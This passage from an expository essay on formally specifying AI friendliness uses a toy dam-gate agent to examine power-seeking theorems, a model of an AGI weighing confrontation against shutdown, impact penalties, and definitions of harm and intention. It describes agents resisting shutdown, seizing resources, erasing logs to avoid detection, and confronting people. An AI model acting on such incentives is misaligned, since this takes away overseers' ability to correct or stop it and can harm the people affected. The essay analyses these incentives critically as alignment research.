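The formula uses the best policy for each reward function, not the policy the program follows, so it measures power apart from its use, as the inspector wanted. A program that always holds, one that always releases slowly and one that always releases fully all have a power of 3/4.

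However, the number depends on how we count outcomes, as the number of distinct acts in a Cartesian frame does. If the states record only "dry" and "flooded", the power falls to 2/3. If they distinguish 98 slightly different slow releases, there are 100 states and the power rises to about 0.99, although the gate is the same. The power also depends on the distribution over goals. Turner and colleagues point out that if the only goal under consideration is to be shut down, the shutdown state has the maximum possible power. A figure of 3/4 therefore means little without the list of states and the distribution, and is more useful for comparing two situations within one model.

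The definition also ignores whether an agent knows how to reach an outcome. The safe's three-digit code is unknown, but some policy enters it correctly. With two possible states, open and shut, an agent with a single attempt therefore has a power of 2/3. Turner and colleagues, who raise the same problem about picking a winning lottery ticket, offer a second version that replaces the best policy for each reward function with the policy the agent would actually come up with. An agent that wants the safe open can then only guess, and its power is about 0.5002, barely above that of an agent with no choice. This version is closer to what people mean by capability, but calculating it requires knowing what the agent would do with a different goal. That is clear only when the program's text states the goal separately from the planner.

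An older measure, *empowerment*, uses no rewards. It is the maximum mutual information between the agent's actions and what the agent observes *n* steps later, or how much one could learn about the actions from the observation. In a deterministic world, this is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach, so the gate agent has log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, and an agent with a stuck gate has zero. Turner and colleagues object that someone has to choose *n*, and that in some environments the value keeps changing as *n* alternates between odd and even.

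They also show that empowerment can miss control over the route to an outcome. Suppose one agent chooses between holding and a slow release on Monday and again on Tuesday, while another has to repeat its Monday choice on Tuesday. Each can reach two states on either day, so each has one bit of empowerment at either horizon. If the reward for each result on each day is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the first agent's best total averages 1.33 and the second's averages 1.23, because the second often has to give up the better result on one day to get it on the other.

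### What the power-seeking theorems prove

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that advanced AI systems of almost any design would tend to protect themselves and gather resources. Bostrom developed this into the thesis of *instrumental convergence*, which holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate goals because those goals help with a wide range of final goals. Turner and colleagues set out to prove a precise version of this thesis.

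Suppose the gate agent can move freely among its three states, or it can let people shut it down, which leads to a fourth state that it can't leave. Four different rewards can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways. If the agent maximises its long-run average reward, shutdown is best only when the shutdown state has the highest reward, which happens in 6 of the 24 assignments. Staying on is best in the other 18.

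The general proof works by swapping rewards. Whenever shutdown is best, exchanging its reward with that of the slow release makes staying on best. Each assignment that favours shutdown therefore has its own partner that favours staying on, so assignments favouring shutdown can't outnumber those favouring staying on. In the theorem, "most" means that for any starting set of rewards, at least as many rearrangements favour keeping the options as favour giving them up.

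The main theorem compares sets of long-run patterns of states that an agent can settle into. If one set contains a relabelled copy of another, ending up in the larger set is optimal for at least as many rearrangements of the reward function as ending up in the smaller. Shutdown is a single pattern with no way out, so optimal policies tend to avoid it. In Pac-Man, a player who dies is left with one "game over" screen, while a player who stays alive can reach thousands of patterns. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, although most of them don't resemble the game's score.

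The theorem assumes a finite environment that the agent observes fully, and a policy that maximizes long-run average reward. A companion result covers every discount rate but requires exact symmetries that few environments have. Turner and colleagues note that learned policies are rarely optimal, and that they haven't proved that a superintelligent AI would seek power. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) relaxes the optimality assumption with theorems that cover a wide range of decision procedures whose goals can be changed by changing their parameters. Under these theorems, the share of parameter settings that lead to power-seeking grows with the power at stake.

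The theorem is not true by definition, even though power is the ability to get what one wants. Turner and colleagues show this with a small environment in which one action leads to a power of 3/4 and another to a power of 2/3. With uniformly distributed rewards, the second action is still optimal with probability 2/3, because going to the more powerful position is a detour for most goals.

### From most goals to one agent

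Counting goals tells us little about any one agent. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them. A defender of the theorem could reply that the agent might easily have ended up with other values. Thorstad answers with a choice between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Swapping the two values would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he nearly became one. If we add blackmail and murder to the options, most rearrangements favour a crime, but he is no more likely to commit one.

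Likewise, engineers who train an agent to release water slowly through the gate aren't choosing one of the 24 assignments at random. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but they warn that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. The theorem can't settle this disagreement because it doesn't model training.

Thorstad's second objection is to the counting. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that an agent can enter but never leave, where it does harmless things such as counting sheep. Suppose the gate agent's Dreamland has ten states. There are now 13 states in all, and the highest reward falls in Dreamland in 10 out of 13 assignments, or about 77 per cent. The same reasoning that implied most agents would resist shutdown now implies that most would enter Dreamland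 willingly. If defenders of the theorem accept this, the danger is easy to remove. If they reply that a sensible agent would treat all ten states as much the same, they give up the assumption that made the single shutdown state look unattractive.

This is a serious objection to treating the share of reward functions as a probability. It is a weaker objection to using the theorem to warn designers that they can't assume an agent will accept shutdown just because nobody gave it a reason to resist.

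Even an agent that does seek power may do no harm. Thorstad notes that power in Turner's sense is equally useful to an agent that wants to benefit humanity, save the whales or drink green tea. He adds that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. To argue that power-seeking would lead to catastrophe, one therefore has to show that an agent would want power enough to disempower humanity for it. Thorstad also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering people might close off options, because it would leave the agent with fewer others to interact with.

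In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) asks how much we can predict about an agent if we know nothing of its final goals. He considers agents that maximise expected utility in a finite tree of choices and chance events. He drops the assumption that rewards add up over time and lets the agent have any utility function over final outcomes. To represent ignorance of the agent's goals, he treats its utility function as random, with every rearrangement of its values among the outcomes equally likely. He concludes that there is some truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal, but that we can't always rank an agent's options by power without knowing more about what it wants.

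Options can't always be ranked by how much power they give. Suppose option A gives an agent a free choice between two outcomes, while option B gives it an even chance of a free choice among 100 outcomes, and otherwise one fixed outcome. If each outcome has an independent 90 per cent chance of satisfying the agent, A succeeds 99 per cent of the time and B 95 per cent. If each has only a 1 per cent chance, A succeeds about 2 per cent of the time and B about 32 per cent. Which option is better depends on how easily the agent is satisfied, because a fussy agent gains more from the chance of a wide choice than it loses by giving up a guaranteed choice between two. Tarsney finds that convergence is more useful for prediction when an agent has a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. This makes sense because an agent that can have any outcome gets its favourite, whatever that is.

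Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, had already avoided counting goals by stating conditions on a particular agent's goal. They divide the universe into separate regions and define the agent's utility as the sum of the values it assigns to each region's final state. Resources from one region allow further actions in others. Suppose the value the agent assigns to one region's final state can vary by at most Δ*u*. If the agent can extract resources there without any lasting loss, and those resources let it gain more than Δ*u* elsewhere, then every optimal strategy extracts resources from that region.

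Suppose the gate agent sells electricity to a distant city and can get more out of the valley only by flooding it, which would add 30 to the agent's utility. If the state of the valley changes its utility by at most 20, every optimal strategy floods the valley. If a flooded valley lowers its utility by 100, as in the town's table, flooding leaves the agent worse off overall. The premise is about this agent's goal, so one can check it against a program that specifies that goal.

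A little concern for a region isn't enough to protect it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe a toy universe made of bits, in which an agent wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it values. It can burn a bit for energy to flip another. In a region it doesn't value, it burns every bit or all but one, as long as there is enough work to do elsewhere. In a region it does value, it leaves at most one 0 and may still burn some of the bits. People who live in a region and want to keep its 0s are therefore harmed whether or not the agent values it. The agent would trade with them only while trading gained it more than taking their resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit that their theorems are not mathematically difficult and that their agent is unrealistic, because it always finds the best strategy and isn't part of the world it acts on.

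### The theorem that an aligned AGI never confronts people

A more recent theorem seems to promise friendliness itself. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, asks when an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most kinds of intellectual work, would seize control from people. In his model the agent earns a reward *r* at each step. While people are in control, they shut it down with probability *p* at each step, after which it earns nothing. It can instead *confront* them, which always succeeds, costs it *C* once, and removes the risk of shutdown for good. Its incentive to confront is the difference between the values of the two courses:

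Δ = [−*C* + γ*r*/(1 − γ)] − *r*/(1 − γ(1 − *p*))

With γ = 0.99, *p* = 0.01 and *r* = 1, cooperation is worth 50.25 and confrontation is worth 99 − *C*. The agent therefore confronts people if *C*, the penalty for doing so, is less than 48.75.

Theorem 1 states that an aligned AGI never chooses confrontation. Saklakov represents alignment by a cost *C* so large that Δ is negative, and the proof is that an agent with a negative Δ does better by cooperating. The theorem therefore assumes friendliness in its premise. It establishes that an agent won't attack people if it would lose by doing so and always does what is best for itself. It doesn't help show that a given program has such a *C*, which is the hard part.

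The model also doesn't distinguish good values from physical barriers. If *C* is 60, the agent cooperates whether that number reflects its distaste for harming people or the difficulty of breaking through a steel door. In the second case, safety depends on the door, as it did with the bolt on the gate. A finite *C* also doesn't guarantee cooperation from a more patient agent. If γ rises from 0.99 to 0.999, the threshold rises from 48.75 to about 908, and an agent with *C* = 60 attacks. Even an agent that never confronts anyone can do harm by omission, for example by holding the gate shut in a storm.

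Saklakov's claims about misaligned agents go too far in the other direction. He cites Turner and colleagues for his Proposition 1, which states that for almost all reward functions the best strategy is to avoid or prevent shutdown. They prove only that rearrangements favouring shutdown can't be the majority, and in the gate example these make up a quarter of the total. The proposition also conflicts with his own formula, which gives a negative Δ for an agent with γ = 0.99 that would lose 50 by confronting people. That agent cooperates, although it has no concern for them.

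His second theorem treats the situation as a game and concludes that no stable peace exists if Δ is zero or more, because people who expect an attack will strike first. This conclusion depends on keeping *p* fixed even when people trust the agent. If trust means that they never shut it down, then *p* is 0 and Δ becomes −*C* − *r*, which is negative for any cost of zero or more. By the model's formula, the agent then has no reason to fight. The model therefore doesn't make conflict inevitable, though people would have to give up the off-switch for good to avoid it this way.

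### Penalising changes in power

Instead of proving that an agent won't want power, one can charge it for changing how much it has. Turner's dissertation introduces *attainable utility preservation*, or AUP, for agents whose designers may have specified the wrong reward. The agent receives a reward for its task and a penalty for changing its ability to pursue a set of other, auxiliary goals. In a simple form, it maximises

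R(*s*, *a*) − λ Σᵢ |Qᵢ(*s*, *a*) − Qᵢ(*s*, ∅)|

Here R(*s*, *a*) is the task reward for action *a* in state *s*, and Qᵢ(*s*, *a*) is the best total the agent could still achieve for auxiliary goal *i* after taking that action. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Turner hopes that an agent that stays able to pursue many arbitrary goals will also stay able to pursue the right one once its designers have corrected their mistake. For instance, a factory robot that spills paint makes every goal that needs a clean floor harder to reach.

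Turner first tested the method in gridworlds, which are small artificial environments made of squares, and then in more complex ones based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die by fixed rules. In the gridworlds, the agents behaved cautiously and kept their options open even when the auxiliary goals were random and carried no information about the right goal. In the Game of Life environments, the method added little computation, and the agents did their assigned tasks as well as they did without it. These results are encouraging for avoiding accidental damage, but Turner says that the dissertation offers no approach that reliably prevents AI agents from seeking power.

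Suppose the engineers at the dam mistakenly reward the agent for flow, giving it 0 for holding the water, 10 for a slow release and 30 for a full one. Its two auxiliary goals are keeping the school open and keeping the road passable. Each has an attainable value of 1 while the town is dry and 0 after a flood, and the penalty weight λ is 15. In normal weather, doing nothing leaves the town dry. A full release would reduce both values by 1, so it scores 30 − 15 × 2 = 0. A slow release scores 10, so the agent chooses it, although nobody has told it that floods are bad. If λ were 5, the full release would score 20 and the agent would flood the town.

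In a storm, the same penalty has the opposite effect. Doing nothing would flood the town, so a slow release, which saves it, counts as a large change and scores 10 − 30 = −20. A full release floods the town just as doing nothing would, so it carries no penalty and scores 30, and the agent opens the gate fully. Penalising only losses of ability wouldn't help, because the slow release would still score only 10.

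A direct limit on power also fails as a definition of friendliness. If a fault in an agent's gate blocks only the slow release, the agent's power in normal weather is 2/3, the same as that of an agent with the steel bolt, but in a storm it floods the town whatever it does. A strict limit would also forbid an agent with a stuck gate from repairing the motor so that it can save the town, because the repair raises its power in normal weather from 1/2 to 3/4. A proof that restricts what an agent can do must therefore also show that the actions left to it are good.

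One could instead protect people's power. Turner and colleagues cite experiments in which an agent that minimised a human player's empowerment behaved as an adversary, while agents that maximised human empowerment were helpful. They add that nobody yet understands formally when an agent's pursuit of its own power takes power away from others. This approach at least measures the power of the people who should benefit, but with the same random rewards, a lever that floods the town adds as much to the townspeople's power as a lever that waters their fields.

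## Stating the condition a friendly agent must meet

Limiting an agent's power doesn't settle which of its remaining actions are acceptable, so a friendliness condition has to judge the action the agent chooses. It could require the agent to maximise a stated value, never enter a forbidden state, do no harm compared with some baseline, or not intend harm. All four can be stated exactly enough for a proof, but each gives the wrong answer in some case at the dam.

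### Maximising a stated value

Let U be the value of a result in the gate's original table, and E[U | π] its average under a policy π. The agent maximises the stated value if

E[U | π] ≥ E[U | π′] for every policy π′

If both kinds of weather occur, the only one of the nine policies that passes is to release slowly in all weather. The policy that holds in normal weather and releases slowly in a storm never floods the town, but it fails because a better policy exists. The condition therefore excludes agents that are harmless but not the best at their job.

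Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015) defends this form of condition. Rules can conflict, and someone then has to decide which one gives way. A utility function settles such conflicts in advance, and it can express any preferences that compare every pair of outcomes and contain no cycles.

The function also has to be the right one. Hibbard imagines a company called Omniscience, whose AI talks to all its customers and learns a model of society too complex for any person to follow. The chief executive gives up trying to direct the AI and tells it, "Maximize profits." A human manager would weigh this instruction against norms such as not stealing and not killing. The AI would consider only the legal costs of breaking those norms, and would break them if it found a way to avoid the costs.

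The same can happen at the dam. Suppose the agent earns 10 from a slow release and 30 from a full one, but is fined 100 for a flood if investigators trace it to the gate, which happens with probability *p*. A full release then has an expected value of 30 − 100*p*, which is more than 10 when *p* is below 0.2. An agent that can get *p* below 0.2 by erasing its logs will therefore flood the town and still meet the condition.

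### Forbidden states

No profit can make up for a flood if the condition simply forbids floods. Let *F* be the set of forbidden states, and *sₜ*(π, *x*) the state at time *t* when the agent follows π in weather *x*. The condition is

*sₜ*(π, *x*) ∉ *F* for every weather *x* and every time *t*

When *F* is the set of flooded states, this is the trial condition from the start, and two of the nine policies satisfy it. The condition doesn't require probabilities or a numerical value for a flood.

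However, a condition that forbids certain states gives no guidance when every action leads to one of them. In an exceptional storm, for example, a slow release might flood one street, at a value of −30, while holding the water or releasing it fully would flood the whole town, at −100. The agent fails the condition whatever it does, so the condition can't distinguish an agent that floods one street from one that floods the town. Exempting exceptional storms would excuse both agents. Ranking the forbidden states would separate the two agents, but the ranking would again be a stated value.

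The list of forbidden states may also be incomplete. An agent could keep the town dry by sending the water into a village that nobody listed, and it would still pass the test. Hibbard thinks that people can't adequately describe their values with any set of rules, and that an AI should learn those values statistically instead.

### Harm compared with a default action

People care about how an outcome came about as well as what it is. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) gives the example of a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent. Although 80 per cent of patients live under either treatment, doctors systematically prefer treatment 1 because it never kills anyone who would have survived without it.

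To capture the difference, Richens and his co-authors compare what happened with what would have happened under a *default action* ā. If an agent takes action *a* in context *x* and the outcome is *y*, the harm is

h(*a*, *x*, *y*) = Σ P(*Y*_ā = *y*\* | *a*, *x*, *y*) · max{0, U(ā, *x*, *y*\*) − U(*a*, *x*, *y*)}

The sum runs over the outcomes *y*\* that the default action might have produced. Each term is the probability of that outcome, given what actually happened, times the amount by which the person would have been better off. Taking the maximum with 0 drops cases where the person would have been no better off. Those cases count towards the *benefit* b, whose formula is the same but with the two utilities swapped.

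Let survival be worth 1 and death 0, with no treatment as the default. Treatment 2 kills a fifth of the half who would have lived, so its expected harm is 0.1. It also saves four fifths of the half who would have died, for a benefit of 0.4. Treatment 1 has a harm of 0 and a benefit of 0.3. In both cases, benefit minus harm is 0.3, which is an instance of a general theorem:

E[U | *a*] − E[U | ā] = E[b | *a*] − E[h | *a*]

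An agent that maximises expected utility is indifferent to harm, because it will accept any increase in harm that comes with an equal increase in benefit. Richens and colleagues propose that the agent maximise U − λh instead, where U is utility, h is harm and λ is the agent's aversion to harm. Treatment 1 then scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ, so an agent with any positive λ prefers treatment 1.

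They also prove that no objective based only on the context, the action and the outcome reliably avoids needless harm. An action is needlessly harmful if another action has at least as high an expected utility and a lower expected harm. For any such objective, under mild conditions, there is some change in how actions lead to outcomes after which an agent maximising it may do needless harm, even if it retrains. An agent that maximises the user's own expected utility can do needless harm only when two actions tie in expected utility, as the two treatments do, because no other action has a higher expected utility than its choice. It could break ties in favour of the less harmful action, but then it would have to calculate harm.

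Aversion to harm differs from aversion to risk. In another example from Richens and colleagues, an AI assistant manages Alice's investment and can make a trade that adds $10 to her return whatever the market does. An assistant that penalises variance never makes this trade and may cancel the investment instead, because its objective treats losses the assistant causes the same as losses the market would have caused anyway. An assistant that penalises harm never lowers her expected return. Using a model learned from trials of the drug aripiprazole, Richens and colleagues also found that a dose somewhat below the most effective one cut expected harm by 90 per cent and the treatment effect by only 2 per cent.

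The calculation requires more than trial data, because no trial can observe the same patient both with and without treatment. If 50 per cent of patients survive untreated and 80 per cent survive with treatment 2, the treatment's harm could be anywhere from 0 to 0.2. It is 0 if everyone who dies under treatment would also have died without it, and 0.2 if they would all have lived without it. A proof that an agent does no harm therefore requires a world model that contains more than these statistics.

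### The baseline at the dam

The gate's table lists exactly one result for each action in each weather, so the harm of an action is the value of the default action minus the value of the action taken, or 0 if the difference is negative. The table below shows the harm under two defaults.

| Weather and action | Harm if holding is the baseline | Harm if slow release is the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, hold | 0 | 10 |
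| Normal, release slowly | 0 | 0 |
| Normal, release fully | 100 | 110 |
| Storm, hold | 0 | 100 |
| Storm, release slowly | 0 | 0 |
| Storm, release fully | 0 | 100 |

Suppose the friendliness condition is that harm is always 0. With holding as the baseline, six of the nine policies pass, and four of those six flood the town in every storm. A full release in a storm does no harm by this measure, because holding would also have flooded the town. With slow release as the baseline, only one policy passes. An agent that holds in normal weather fails because it misses a benefit of 10, which counts as harm under the formula.

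Richens and colleagues consider it an advantage that the user of the definition picks the default. Alice merely fails to benefit Bob if she keeps her golf clubs instead of giving them to him, but a shop clerk harms Bob by withholding clubs he has already paid for. The events have the same causal structure, but the clerk owes Bob the clubs and Alice doesn't. Similarly, whether a missed release of water harms the town depends on whether the town has a right to the water.

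The default can also vary with the context. If the default is to hold in normal weather and release slowly in a storm, the only policies that do no harm are the two that never flood the town. However, whoever picks this default has already decided that the agent owes the town protection from storms but not a useful flow.

These problems are less serious for an agent that maximises U − λh. In a storm, with holding as the baseline, a slow release scores 0 and the other actions score −100, so the agent saves the town even though flooding it would count as harmless. Comparing outcomes with a baseline also works better than forbidding particular states. In the exceptional storm, a slow release that loses one street does no harm under either baseline, because neither default would have led to a better result.

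### A default outcome instead of a default action

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default level of utility, *d*, so they don't need a default action. An action *a* that leads to outcome *o* harms a person if

1. U(*o*) < *d*, and
2. for some alternative action *a*′ and some better outcome *o*′, taking *a* rather than *a*′ caused *o* rather than *o*′.

This works well at the dam. With *d* = 0, holding in normal weather does no harm because its value isn't below 0. Holding in a storm does harm because −100 is below 0 and a slow release would have been better. The only policies that pass are the two that never flood the town, and the same is true for any *d* above −100 and up to 0. With *d* = 10, holding in normal weather does harm, but a slow release in a storm doesn't, because no other action would have been better. The choice of *d* again depends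 on what people can expect. In an example from Beckers and colleagues, not tipping a waiter harms the waiter in the United States but not in European countries where nobody expects a tip.

The meaning of "caused" matters when something else would have done the same harm. Suppose the gate agent floods the town at noon, and a landslide would have flooded it at one o'clock. The town would have flooded that day even if the agent had not acted, so if we only compare the two outcomes, we find no harm. Beckers and colleagues allow some facts to stay as they actually were while the action changes. If we hold fixed the fact that the landslide didn't flood the town, a different action would have kept the town dry, so the agent caused the flood. Richens and colleagues can get the same answer by counting only the effects along certain causal paths. Beckers and colleagues object that this gives the modeller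 too much freedom to pick paths that produce the desired result.

Keeping facts fixed can also lead us to class an act as harmful when it seems harmless. In a counterexample from Richens and colleagues, a soldier is drowning while two enemy sharpshooters watch the river. The first will shoot the soldier if his officer swims out to help, and the second will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier. If we keep fixed the fact that the first sharpshooter didn't fire, a rescue would have succeeded, so the officer harmed the soldier under the causal definition. But the soldier would have been shot whatever the officer did. A friendliness condition based on this definition could rule out an agent that had no way to prevent a death.

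The definition also depends on the list of options. In an example from Beckers and colleagues, Bob's self-driving car steers into a fence to avoid a stationary car, and the crash injures him. They call this harm but not *strict* harm, because doing nothing would have injured him much more. Bob claims that if the car had warned him, he could have avoided hitting either one. If "warn Bob" is one of the car's options and he is right about his driving, the car strictly harmed him. A condition that forbids only strict harm is therefore too lenient if someone leaves a good option off the list.

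One can check either definition by hand on a small model like the gate's. The causal definition is harder to use on larger models, because deciding whether harm occurred is at least as hard as deciding what caused what, which is intractable in general. The default level of utility suits the gate better because it doesn't count a missed benefit as harm, but for a proof about a more complicated system, the explicit baseline is better because one can calculate with it.

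### Intended harm

A condition could instead forbid an agent to cause harm on purpose. The definition in Halpern (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, a paper written with Max Kleiman-Weiner, starts from a simple test. If an agent acts in order to affect something, it would have no reason to act once that thing was certain to turn out the same way regardless. Let G be the agent's own utility, which may differ from U. Roughly, the agent intends to affect a variable *O* by doing *a* if, for some alternative *a*′,

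E[G | *a*] ≤ E[G | *a*′, with *O* fixed at the value it has under *a*]

Suppose a gate agent gets 10 for a full reservoir and cares about nothing else. In a storm, it holds the water back, which floods the town. If the reservoir were certain to stay full, a slow release would also earn 10 and the agent would have no reason to hold, so it intends to keep the reservoir full. If the flood were certain, a slow release would still earn 0 and the agent would go on holding, so the flood is a side effect. The agent therefore passes a condition that forbids only intended harm, even though it floods the town in every storm. An agent working for a repair company that profits from floods might also hold in a storm, but it would fail the condition because it would lose its reason to hold if the flood were certain.

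Agents can have several reasons for one action. In an example from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, Louis plants a bomb because he gains from the deaths of both Rufus and Sibella. If Rufus were certain to die anyway, Louis would still plant it to kill Sibella, and vice versa. By the simple test, he therefore intended neither death. The full definition allows *O* to be part of a larger set of variables that together remove the agent's reason to act. The set must be minimal, to exclude side effects. If Louis had wanted only Rufus dead, Sibella's death would not have been needed in the set.

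*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) refines this test so that it identifies particular outcomes in particular circumstances. Its example is a recommendation algorithm that maximises the time people spend watching. Sometimes a user falls asleep with the app still running, which is the best result for the algorithm but beyond its control. According to the paper, under the earlier definition the algorithm intends the user to watch only when the user falls asleep. Under the paper's definition, it intends the user to watch only when its choice of content makes the difference. The paper proves that whenever an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in its own model of the world.

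The definition also covers harm that an agent uses as a means. A robot that fetches coffee intends not only to get the beans and run the machine, but also to resist anyone who tries to switch it off before it finishes. If a gate agent floods the town to stop people from reaching its off-switch, it intends the flood too.

Ward and colleagues prove a result that makes some proofs very short. In a diagram of the agent's model, with arrows from causes to effects, an agent can intend an outcome only if a path of arrows leads from its decision to that outcome and on to its utility. To prove that an agent doesn't intend a flood, it is therefore enough to show that no such path exists. There is never such a path if the agent's utility doesn't depend on the flood at all, so the proof is easiest for agents that are indifferent to the town.

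### What a definition of intention assumes about the agent

These calculations require the water-hoarding agent's utility function and beliefs, but no hidden motives. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe an agent's beliefs as a probability distribution over possible causal models, and assume that the agent maximises expected utility. The beliefs matter because an agent can't intend a result it doesn't foresee. In an example from Ward and colleagues, a man driving to his uncle's house to kill him loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. The man didn't intend to kill his uncle in this way, because he didn't know who the pedestrian was. Likewise, a gate agent can't intend to flood a town that isn't in its world model.

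One also has to choose the alternatives to compare with an action, which are called its *reference set*. For example, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and will impress his girlfriend. If the alternative is no job, he intends both results. If the alternative is another job that pays the same, he intends only to impress her. At the dam, if the only alternative to holding the water back during a storm is a full release, even the repair company's agent doesn't intend the flood, because the town floods either way. A friendliness condition has to fix the reference set in advance, because otherwise its author could excuse almost any agent by choosing the alternatives afterward.

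Ward and colleagues offer a second definition that requires no access to the agent's inner model. An agent intended an outcome if it changes its behaviour when that outcome is guaranteed. In the video game CoinRun, for example, a trained agent kept running to the end of the level after researchers put the coin right in front of it, so collecting the coin wasn't a sufficient reason for its running. The two definitions agree if the agent always behaves optimally, however its environment changes, and switches policies only when the new one is strictly better.

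Real systems don't fully meet these assumptions, so the test can mislead. GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 translated the instructions in order to teach him how to make the explosive. A more natural explanation is that the added sentence, which was supposed to hold one outcome fixed, also revealed to the model what the text was for.

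### Two attempts to state the moral content

All four forms leave something unspecified, such as the stated value, the list of forbidden states, the default action or the outcomes that count as bad. Some writers have tried to specify these. In 2009, for example, Tim Freeman proposed motivating an AI by compassion and respect. Roughly, compassion is wanting people to get what they want, and respect is not wanting to do things to them that they don't want. Compassion resembles the form that maximises a stated value, and respect resembles the form that avoids harm compared with a baseline.

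Compassion and respect can conflict. Suppose releasing water would flood one farm, a loss of 50 to its owner, and irrigate a hundred fields, a gain of 1 to the owner of each. If compassion means adding up everyone's gains and losses, the total is +50 and the agent floods the farm. If respect makes each person's loss count three times, the total is 100 − 150 = −50 and the agent doesn't. The agent has to measure harm separately for each person, because the unweighted total rises and the agent would find no harm if it compared only totals. Someone must also choose the number three, since the idea of respect doesn't determine it.

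Kornai (2014), in *Bounding the impact of AGI*, hopes to derive the content from logic alone. He starts from the observation that no AI can square the circle with ruler and compass, however intelligent it is and whatever it wants, because mathematicians have proved this impossible. He wants to bind AI systems to a moral principle in the same way. His candidate is the *principle of generic consistency* of the philosopher Alan Gewirth, which requires every agent to respect the freedom and well-being of others as well as its own. In outline, Gewirth argues:

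1. I act voluntarily for some purpose, which I regard as good.
2. I need freedom and well-being to act for any purpose, so I must regard them as necessary goods.
3. I therefore have a right to them.
4. Other agents who act for purposes have the same right.

Kornai proposes to turn Gewirth's full 380-page argument into a proof that a computer can check. This would require a logic of intentions that persist over time. Another difficulty is that Gewirth mostly ignores the time and resources that reasoning takes. Kornai considers both difficulties serious but not fatal.

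The philosophical objections are harder to answer. One critic, Kai Nielsen, thought that denying a moral principle can't be self-contradictory, and that the task was to find where Gewirth's argument fails. It may fail at the step from needing something to having a right to it, since an agent can need others to leave it alone, and even threaten them if they don't, without believing that they owe it anything. Another critic complained that Gewirth reduces evil to a logical error. Kornai replies that this is the point, because the more competent AI systems would then restrain the less competent ones.

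An AI can't square the circle, whatever it believes, but even a valid proof wouldn't stop it from flooding a town. The proof would show only that it ought not to. Kornai concedes that people often live with contradictions and deceive themselves. In remarks he calls speculative, he suggests that AI systems that accept the principle might have an evolutionary advantage, and he hopes for a theorem showing that no system of logic can outperform others without also proving the principle. Such a theorem would still be about what a system can prove, so it wouldn't guarantee how the system acts.

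It is also unclear whom the principle would cover. An AI might not recognise people as agents with purposes, just as few people worry about poisoning termites. The principle wouldn't apply to a simple gate program, which doesn't choose its own goals. Kornai regards such a program as an instrument and holds its creator responsible. The principle would also give people only limited protection. Kornai sums up its practical content as "first, do no harm", which doesn't require an AI to benefit anyone. The principle therefore needs a baseline, as the formula for harm does.

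### Exact conditions with the wrong content

A proof can be valid even if the baseline is wrong or the table leaves out storms. If the default action is to hold, a program that holds in all weather provably does no harm relative to that baseline, because it always takes the default action. Logic can help here only by deriving consequences, such as those in the table of harms, that people can compare with their own judgement.

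If nobody can define friendliness completely, proving narrower conditions may still be worthwhile. One could prove that a program acts correctly in situations much simpler than the whole world, that it has no security holes of a certain kind, or that its reports about its own calculations are accurate. Kornai also argues for settling for less, because a weaker conclusion can have a simpler and more reliable proof. For example, a crude lower limit on the number of ways to choose 500 books from 1,000 is enough to show that no computer could try them all. Hibbard thinks ethical properties are so difficult to prove that designers should estimate and minimise the probability of failure instead. That may be the best available approach for an AI that learns from the whole of society, but parts of a system can be simple enough for proof.

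Suppose the gate program sends its orders to the motor as binary codes, with 00 for hold, 01 for a slow release and 11 for a full release. If an electrical fault flips the first digit of 01, the motor releases fully and floods the town. Engineers can replace the codes with 000, 011 and 101, any two of which differ in two digits. One flipped digit then produces a code that isn't on the list, and the motor can reject it and signal the program to resend the order. A proof that no single flipped digit turns one order into another has nine cases, one for each digit of each code. The proof doesn't depend on the value of a flood or the choice of a baseline, and it applies equally to a program that sends the wrong order.

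## Proving that a program meets the condition

The proof about flipped digits doesn't depend on what the gate program decides. Engineers can prove in the same way that the town stays dry, provided that every policy open to the agent is safe. Otherwise they have to prove that the policy the agent actually follows is safe. Let Π be the set of policies open to the agent and π₀ the policy its program carries out:

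Options proof: for every π in Π and every weather *x*, π does not flood the town in *x*

Policy proof: for every weather *x*, π₀ does not flood the town in *x*

If π₀ belongs to Π, an options proof makes a policy proof unnecessary.

### Locking the gate

With all nine policies open, an options proof is impossible because seven of them flood the town. The steel bolt removes the full release and leaves four policies, but two of those still flood the town by holding in a storm. The engineers could replace the bolt with a lock between the program and the motor. The lock blocks every order for a full release, and in a storm it turns any order into a slow release. The agent can then choose only between holding and releasing slowly in normal weather, which leaves two policies. The proof has three cases, none worth −100: holding in normal weather is worth 0, a slow release in normal weather 10, and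 a slow release in a storm 0.

The engineers no longer have to prove anything about the agent's choices, so they can replace the program without redoing the proof, as with Jilk's filter. The work also grows slowly with the number of kinds of weather report. With ten kinds, there would be 59,049 policies but at most 30 combinations of report and action to check.

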